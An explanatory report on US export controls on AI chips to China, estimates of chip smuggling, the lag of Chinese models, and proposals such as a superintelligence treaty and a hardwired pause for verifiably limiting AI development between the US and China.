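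| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces a worldwide licensing rule, which the Trump administration declines to enforce |
| April 2025 | The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, needs a licence, but only until July |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries |

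Nvidia's H200 was about 18 months behind the company's best chips when the United States reopened sales to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The US government takes a quarter of the proceeds. From December 2025 through May 2026, it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, Reuters reports.

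China itself held up some deliveries of chips that the United States had approved for sale. Chinese customs officials initially blocked the H200, according to TIME. Officials also told some technology companies that they could buy it only in special circumstances, such as for university research. In 2025, China had restricted imports of the H20 soon after the United States allowed them again. The Chinese government wants a domestic chip industry, although the country's AI companies want the best chips they can get, so China's own policy was part of what limited their access in 2026.

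Until November 2026, American rules mostly governed where chips were sent, so Chinese companies could legally rent computing power from data centres abroad, mainly in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that these rentals supplied 24 percent of China's AI compute, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

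The Commerce Department's new rule, announced on 16 November, is meant to limit the use of American chips to train China's best models, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that would give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will also need a licence. The historian Chris Miller told Mint that the rule would be a big shift even with "half-hearted enforcement", but data centres that already serve Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a licence.

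### How many chips were smuggled

Chinese buyers have also obtained chips that the United States had banned from export to China. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Researchers have tried to estimate how many chips have been smuggled.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated AI chip smuggling in 2024 by extrapolating from known cases, and the newsletter ChinaTalk extended CNAS's figures to 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives the highest, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause of Jensen Huang's departure*.

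| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | "Recent years" | Hardware drawing over 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

The first three estimates agree partly because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's numbers and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. Epoch counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and news reports, though courts have yet to rule on most of these allegations. To guess how much smuggling remains undiscovered, it assumed that investigators and journalists find between 10 and 80 percent of the total. The low end of that range implies eight times as much smuggling as the high end.

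Customs records give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The SemiAnalysis figure is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware converts it into as many as 1.5 million chips by dividing the total power by the power of one chip, but the number is lower if SemiAnalysis's total includes electricity for servers and cooling.

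Epoch AI's central estimate implies that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI compute but only about 3 percent of the world's, or about 7 percent at the top of its range. Epoch also estimates that 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Smuggling has therefore helped Chinese developers a great deal without bringing them close to American companies in computing power. In an earlier post, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch judged that smugglers were unlikely to move the millions of chips needed to narrow the gap much.

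Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so if most of the 900,000 approved chips were H200s and all of them arrived, they would add more compute than Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

Penalties have come late. In March 2026, US prosecutors brought their largest case, which involves $2.5 billion worth of servers. They say at least $510 million worth had reached China the year before. Authorities investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips, for more than two years before the United States put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026. A late penalty may deter other smugglers, but it does not bring back chips already running in a Chinese data centre. The United States is now sending more export-control officers to its embassies, and Malaysia's trade minister says data centres there will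 have to disclose their GPU imports.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

Chinese companies have nevertheless built capable models. DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, which rivalled a leading OpenAI model at a much lower cost. Its parent company, the investment fund High-Flyer, had spent roughly $180 million on two data centres before the controls began. Only four other companies in China then had as many chips, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. By August 2026, the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's models profitable, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026).

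DeepSeek's models, GLM and Kimi are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Most leading American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer. Since the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, researchers often estimate how far Chinese models lag by testing a new open model and finding how long ago the best closed models performed equally well.

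Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines many tests of general ability. In May 2026 it found that open models had been an average of four months behind the leading models since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It also found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

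The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which might take a human expert 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was probably more than seven months behind on this longer task, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model at hacking even when it was new.

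The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found larger gaps. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across five fields (CAISI, 2026). It later judged GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model, about equal overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

| Tester | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability of Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General ability of open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
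| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking, so the narrowing that AISI saw may not have lasted. The real gaps could also be wider than most of these tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, which developers cannot practise on, as on public ones. A four-month gap on a public index might therefore be closer to eight months in reality.

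### What a short gap says about the controls

The controls may have slowed Chinese developers even though the gap is only a few months. To know what the controls accomplished, we would have to know how large the gap would have been without them, and Epoch's American and Chinese series begins in 2023, after the first controls. Chinese developers might have drawn level, or taken the lead, if they could have bought as many chips as they wanted. This is the selection effect in reverse, because an export ban can be judged a failure when progress continues, even if progress would have been faster without it.

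The gap also reflects controls that had large exceptions. In 2024 Chinese customers legally received about a million Nvidia chips, most of them versions that Nvidia had weakened to fit the rules, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Chinese companies also had chips they had bought before 2022, and they rented others abroad or smuggled them in. The record is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese developers would do under strict controls.

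Following is also easier than leading. Followers know that a capability is possible, can read what others have published, and can train a model partly on the answers of a better one, a process called *distillation*. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of two American models. Nobody has proved this, and the developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios. If distillation explains much of the short gap, Chinese developers depend on American progress and would have more trouble advancing without it.

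Finally, a lag in months does not measure how much AI a country can use. A developer needs compute to train a model and more to run it for each customer. Two countries could have equally good models while one runs ten times as many copies.

Some signs suggest that the shortage is hurting Chinese developers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that this gap makes it harder for such companies to run experiments. Janet Egan of CNAS told TIME that limited access to chips had been "the primary constraint" on China's AI progress. Since the November rule, several Chinese developers have reportedly stretched the time between releases from six months to a year or more. That claim comes from *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investment site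 that attributes it to ABC News, and a few weeks is too short a time to be sure that the rule is the cause.

The controls probably delayed Chinese developers, though nobody has measured well by how much. They did not keep any particular capability out of China for long. A delay of several months may be worth having if the aim is to preserve an American lead. If the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from spreading at all, the delay only gives others time to prepare, which is how AISI describes the gap in hacking skills.

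### How efficiency lowers the barrier

Even a perfect ban on chip sales would weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute by improving model design, training methods and data. According to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, Epoch estimated that this efficiency doubles about every eight months for language models, with a 95 percent range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

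Other estimates of the yearly gain go up to about sixfold. Some analysts claim gains of 16-fold to 60-fold for developers catching up to a level someone else has already reached, but these higher figures are far less well established.

Small differences in the yearly rate become enormous within a few years. If a training run takes N chips today and efficiency improves g-fold a year, then after t years the same result takes

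N / gᵗ

chips. The table applies this to the 25,000 chips that trained GPT-4, assuming the same type of chip and the same training time.

| Yearly gain | Gain over three years | Chips needed after three years | Years until the need falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27-fold | About 930 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | About 120 | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | 4,096-fold | About 6 | 1.7 |

A gain of 60-fold a year would compound to 216,000-fold over three years, enough for one chip to do the work in about a ninth of the original time. This is hard to believe, and the highest rates probably do not last three years.

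Among the models Epoch AI has scored, some newer ones have come close to or surpassed older ones with far less training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scored 146 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 with about an eleventh of the compute that Epoch attributes to GPT-5, which had scored 150 five months earlier, though Epoch calls its GPT-5 compute figure speculative. Comparisons like the second one give a very high rate of catching up, but they count everything the follower learned from the leader as a gain in efficiency.

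Better training methods also weaken rules that set a fixed limit on the number of chips. The November limit is about 750 H100s. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on A100s, which are about a third as fast, so its training would have taken roughly 8,000 H100s in 2023. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the same training would take about 300 after three years, which is below the limit. The United States would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same capability, and each cut would affect more ordinary users. Centrifuges similarly made uranium easier to enrich, but over decades.

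### Matching the frontier and passing it

A ban on reaching today's level of AI would become harder to enforce each year. More developers could gather enough chips, the necessary data centre would be smaller and easier to overlook, and everyone would know that this level could be reached. Chinese developers are less than a year behind, so such a ban would already be too late to restrict most of what current models can do.

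A ban on building AI systems more capable than today's best would be different, because there is no such system yet to distil or copy. Building one would also probably take more chips than any model so far, since the compute that developers use for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Only a handful of companies have that much compute, and their largest data centres use as much electricity as a city.

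To take invented numbers, suppose that matching the frontier takes 100,000 chips and that the next big advance would take a million with today's methods. A developer with 100,000 chips would need methods ten times as efficient to make that advance. If efficiency grew threefold a year, that would take about two years and one month, and if it grew sixfold, about 15 months. The 16-fold rate should not apply, because it depends on having another developer to follow. Progress might slow under a ban, since researchers test new methods by running experiments on large numbers of chips. If the research continued anyway, the ban would need to keep lowering its limit on compute, or eventually cover the research too.

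Export controls cannot impose this kind of ban, because they do not restrict American companies, which can buy all the chips they can afford. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so American companies would most likely be the first to go further. The United States would have to stop them itself. If it did so without China's agreement, Chinese developers could catch up within months. They would then need far more compute to pull ahead, and the chip controls would determine how long it took them to get it.

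## Proposals for a verified agreement to limit AI

Researchers have drafted several agreements under which the United States and China would both limit AI development. These plans rely on both difficulty of access and international agreement. The scarcity of AI chips would make cheating expensive and easy to detect, and the agreement would keep the chips scarce or supervised.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

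In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to postpone *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. The ban would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which the team says could take decades.

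The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as it allows, and training GPT-4 probably took about twenty times as many. People could keep using models that already exist.

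Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the same computing power in other chips, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can in theory do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps half of that, so 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower training limit and about four years to reach the upper one. Small laboratories could therefore work without inspectors, while a banned training run would normally need a cluster that the owner has to declare.

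A fixed limit would still allow better models over time as training methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run at the upper limit would be equivalent to about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations with today's methods, more than GPT-4 probably needed. The draft therefore lets members change the limits. It also bans some research, including work on better training algorithms and anything that would undermine the inspections.

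The United States and China would start as the only members of the council that governs the agreement, and each could verify compliance itself. Aaron Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the two countries agreed but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the agreement might last a couple of years before a third country caught up. The draft therefore aims for worldwide membership and offers members security and access to AI for permitted uses. Countries that refuse to join would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could disrupt a dangerous project. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher includes destroying infrastructure among the possible measures.

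These penalties could deter a small country, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and enormous economies. If one of those two cheated, the main penalty would be that the other resumed its own AI development. Like the tariffs in Downs and colleagues' trade model, this penalty could be imposed quickly, since both countries would still have chips and engineers. But if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, resuming development would also endanger the country imposing the penalty.

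The closest precedent is the nuclear system of declared material, inspectors and supplier controls. However, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five leading powers keep their weapons and required other members not to acquire any, whereas the draft AI agreement would place the greatest demands on the two countries that are furthest ahead. Its drafters acknowledge that it would give up the American lead and that inspections could leak sensitive information. It is a very deep agreement in Downs and colleagues' sense, so it would need unusually strong enforcement.

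Scher and colleagues say their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will to do so does not exist. They propose building up to it in stages.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed what they call a *hardwired pause*, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new leading models, for perhaps ten years. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician Will Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised the plan in Mint. Fithian and Holliday explained it further in a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

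Training repeatedly adjusts a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. *Inference*, running a finished model to answer questions, only reads the weights. A manufacturer can therefore make a chip that is fast at inference but restricts the operations that training needs. In one version, the weights of an approved model are built into the circuit. Such chips already exist, but they don't appeal much to buyers because the built-in model is soon outdated. A pause on new models would remove that drawback.

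Data centres would gradually replace their current chips with inference-only ones. Companies could keep selling AI services, which would make the ban easier to accept. Scientists who need training-capable chips could use them in a few internationally governed centres, where their work would be declared and open to view.

The plan would make AI easier to inspect by changing the hardware. At present, the same chips in the same buildings do both training and inference, so an outsider cannot easily tell which is happening. The chips are also used in many parts of the economy. In Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, arms control has the worst prospects when a technology has both of these features, which they call low distinguishability and high integration. If training and inference used physically different chips, inspectors could learn much of what they need at the factory.

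Removing today's chips would also slow down a state that abandoned the agreement. A data centre full of them, like a centrifuge plant, can switch quickly to a banned use, because its owner can stop serving customers and start training AI models. Without them, the owner would first have to obtain new chips, which would give other governments longer to respond.

The plan depends on a few companies controlling the chip supply chain. Even ASML relies on a single German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors, and each of its most advanced machines travels in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Fithian thinks a handful of governments could control the supply of new chips. This is an access barrier, but much of it would be imposed, because the plan would forbid companies that can make training chips from making them.

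Cheating would also have to be on a large scale to matter. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Going well beyond that level would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, according to the article in Mint. A cheater would have to disguise what all those chips were doing. One person training a small model on a single computer might be impossible to detect, but would not threaten the pause.

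Those figures assume today's training methods. If methods became three times as efficient every year for ten years, work that takes 100,000 chips now would take two chips. At 1.5 times a year, it would take about 1,700. A ten-year pause is therefore plausible only if efficiency gains slow a great deal. They might, since researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments. Eichengreen and his co-authors say that the length of the pause depends on these gains, and that cheating could get easier to hide as training becomes more efficient.

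They mention two other difficulties. Governments would need a reasonably complete census of the chips already in use that can train AI models. Governments would also need to regulate today's leading developers, which could become protected monopolists because nobody could train a model to compete with theirs.

### What inspectors could check

The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what one party might need to prove to another: how it trained a model, which safety tests it ran and with what results, what people use the model for, and how much computing power the party has. Verifying the proposed limits on training requires knowing more specifically where the chips are, what they are being used for, and whether researchers are finding ways to do more with fewer of them.

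| Method | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking production and sales | Where new chips go | Feasible now, because few factories make them |
| Purchase and tax records, power use, intelligence, surprise inspections | Where existing chips are | The sources exist, but a census would take a large effort |
| Inspectors at data centres | Whether chips are training new models or running old ones | Possible with physical access, but intrusive |
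| Monitoring features built into chips | The same, with fewer visits | Needs development |
| Automatic screening of requests and answers | Whether people are using AI for banned research | Only useful if it covers nearly all relevant chips |
| Review of training data | Whether developers are using banned improvements | Needs access to developers' records |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Whether researchers are doing banned work | Needs no new technology |

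*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, judges that tracking newly produced chips is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement proposals, agrees that governments can monitor production and says they could even halt it. It rules out secret factories for leading AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex to hide. The survey also suggests tracking chipmaking machines, because secret factories would become feasible if the agreement later had to cover less powerful chips.

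Fithian is also optimistic about the older chips, because they are expensive business equipment and companies record the purchases and deduct them from their taxes. This is a good argument for ordinary companies in countries with reliable tax records, but a weaker one for smuggled chips and equipment owned by an army or intelligence service.

Methods for checking what chips are doing are less advanced. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access at first, and developing tamper-resistant monitoring features for chips so that fewer visits are needed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 such mechanisms into those for monitoring, verification and enforcement. He observes that engineers have hardly examined many of the mechanisms that policy proposals rely on. Fithian also expects that it will "take some time" before the tools are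 reliable, but he thinks the task is easier because the violations that matter are so large.

Research is harder to monitor than chips because it leaves fewer physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher et al., 2026) considers screening the use of AI models for help with banned research, and reviewing the data that developers train on. Both methods work only on chips that inspectors already monitor, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The paper also relies on interviews and whistleblowers. Defectors did expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after it had run for years.

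In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, argue that an agreement need not wait for better technology. They propose that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This could start quickly, and people inside a company might notice banned research that a chip monitor would miss.

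An inspector who can confirm that an AI company is obeying the rules may also learn its most valuable methods, a problem that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control. A chip feature that reported only whether training was under way would be the AI equivalent of the missile sensor that American negotiators devised for the INF Treaty. If the feature worked, it would make an agreement safer to accept and easier to check.

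*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes starting with disclosure. AI companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power among serving customers, safety work and research to make models more capable. Independent auditors would check the reports, and companies would then have to cap the share that goes to improving capabilities. In the paper's illustration, that share starts at 64 percent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. They consider a year too short to make AI safe and would use it to set up a stronger agreement.

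Their plan needs no new chips and could begin in one country. It relies much less on access barriers than the hardwired pause does, because companies would keep all their hardware and could return to the old division at any time.

### How long a pause could last, and how it would end

Even if both sides comply, a pause may become less stable every year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this using Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They freeze development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips, and all training takes place in audited data centres.

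Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause. If one of them secretly advanced, it would make the same progress faster than at the start, leaving the other less time to react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the secret advance takes a year with the chips available in 2035. If computing power doubled every year and the time fell in proportion, the same advance would take six and a half weeks by 2038. According to the paper, an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a cheater would need a long enough lead to gain a decisive advantage. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating faster each year, even if both countries had followed the rules.

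The hardwired pause would avoid part of this problem, because the supply of training-capable chips would shrink instead of growing. But better training methods would have the same effect as more chips, and neither plan is sure to prevent them.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks what should end such an agreement. He examined the terms of agreements including the START nuclear treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate and the Montreal Protocol. None lists conditions that would void the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early.

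He considers several ways to end an AI agreement. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers would spend the last months preparing to race. A panel of safety experts could decide when to end the agreement, but governments may not want to give that decision to people whose view of the risks differs from theirs. An agreement with no end might deter governments from joining, or lead them to break it if they changed their minds.

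Finke recommends keeping the limits for a fixed period and setting up a new organisation at the start to work out the conditions for relaxing them afterwards. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement started to catch up, members should be able to leave before it finished building one.

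Four months is a shorter notice period than most treaties have. In an earlier study of 86 agreements, about 28 percent had shorter ones. The nuclear treaty requires three months and the landmine treaty six. Finke assumes that reputation would be the main reason to comply, and in that case governments may not join unless they can leave easily. But an easy exit also lets them leave when they feel threatened, as Finland did when it withdrew from the landmine treaty. A government that believed its rival was close to superintelligence would feel at least as threatened.

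He also mentions a stronger design in which each member could shut down the others' AI hardware by withholding a key. This would replace reputation with a physical barrier, but the technology is unproven and governments would be giving a rival power over part of their economy. Finke does not rely on it in his recommendation.

### Objections and replies

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI and wrote a risk assessment for the US government, interviewed arms control negotiators about a possible treaty. Their analysis, *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*, concludes that one is unlikely if politics continues as it is. Jeremie Harris told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to approve it.

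A treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and American politicians are divided over AI. But presidents have often made arms agreements without Senate approval. The 1994 deal with North Korea and the 2015 deal with Iran were both made this way, and each restrained a capable state for a time. A later president can easily drop such a deal, as happened with Iran. The difficulty of winning Senate approval is therefore a stronger reason to expect a fragile agreement than to expect no agreement at all.

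The Harrises expect an AI accident with a large death toll, such as a month-long power failure, to push the two presidents into an emergency deal. They do not oppose such a deal, but they worry it would fail because, in their view, nobody can yet verify with confidence that China has stopped. They want the United States to prepare enforcement tools before the emergency. They differ from Choussat and Khoja mainly on how much confidence a government would need. Auditors could probably find a violation in a company that cooperated with them, but a president who feared losing a race to superintelligence would also want to know about places the auditors had never seen.

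The history of nuclear test bans supports both sides. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 under an informal moratorium. It had no inspectors, which let the Soviet Union prepare a large series of tests during the talks and begin them in September 1961. Negotiators then tried to ban all tests, but the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In 1963 they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. Both superpowers conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

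An AI agreement could end the same way, limiting the largest data centres, which are easy to see, while research continues in smaller ones. The partial ban on nuclear tests still greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and limits on giant training runs might likewise be worth having even if governments could not verify a ban on research.

Distrust between Washington and Beijing is a more immediate obstacle. Seth Center led the State Department's delegation at AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024. He said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" instead of taking the risks seriously. He has since seen more Chinese researchers worry about the risks and the leadership talk about safety a little more openly. But he thinks Beijing might treat an American slowdown as a chance to sell its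 own models around the world. Some American critics expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey it.

China is suspicious too. Its state media described Dario Amodei's call for a global slowdown as a ploy to delay Chinese AI, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an *Economist* article reprinted in Hindustan Times. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had also asked for tighter controls on the sale of chipmaking equipment to China. To Beijing, the chip controls and the slowdown look like parts of one plan. Used on their own, access barriers may allow more time to reach an agreement but make the other side less willing to sign it.

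Supporters reply that an agreement does not require trust. Fithian says the hardwired pause rests only on the assumption that each country would want to pause if it could verify that the other was pausing. That reasonably describes many Cold War agreements. But the two governments may not want to pause at all, and Holliday calls political willingness possibly the hardest part of the plan.

Another objection is that governments have never banned a technology this useful before anyone had built it, a point TsviBT partly conceded on LessWrong. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are usually not the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but argue that superintelligence is uniquely dangerous. In effect, they argue that a government would hold back for its own sake if it came to believe that it could not control what it built, because building it would then have negative expected value.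 Several officials and company leaders have described the danger in such terms, but very few have acted as if the expected value were negative.

Both designs would also keep existing models in use, so governments would give up only the benefits of future systems. Those benefits may be very large, so earlier bans on weapons with modest military value are weak precedents for giving them up, even if they are good precedents for the inspections.

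On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argued that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, and that one country cannot provide this time alone because the American lead over China is much shorter. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, as a signal, and then negotiate. Under his plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind.

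They disagree partly about how hard it is to make AI safe. If it takes a year or two, the United States could use its lead and would need little from China, but if it takes a decade, only an agreement would be enough. The history of weapons treaties cannot show how hard it will be.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, took a middle position in July. It argued that binding agreements with real penalties are probably not possible now, but that each country can improve the safety of its own AI in parallel. This would require less of both governments and no inspectors, so it would not assure either country that the other had stopped doing anything.

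### What governments have agreed so far

The two governments have moved closest to this modest approach. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI, which had not taken place since 2024. After a summit in Washington that September, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American announcement uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wants to replace it. The dialogue does not commit either country to limit superintelligence in the sense that Scher and colleagues use.

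Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China had begun their AI dialogue and were setting up a channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. The channel would work like a nuclear hotline, which helps governments avoid misunderstandings but does not restrict what they build. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russian state media. Such exchanges could eventually help inspectors agree on what to measure.

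Later that month, Trump and Xi met again in China. Bessent told CNBC that they agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The two sides therefore have no agreed text defining which decisions it covers, and neither has a way to check compliance.

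Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee their most advanced AI. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors could still be useful later, because an international agreement would need people with the access and skill to check what developers report.

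As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on training, a count of its chips or foreign inspectors in its data centres. Public opinion may not be the main obstacle in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, which found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. But at the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
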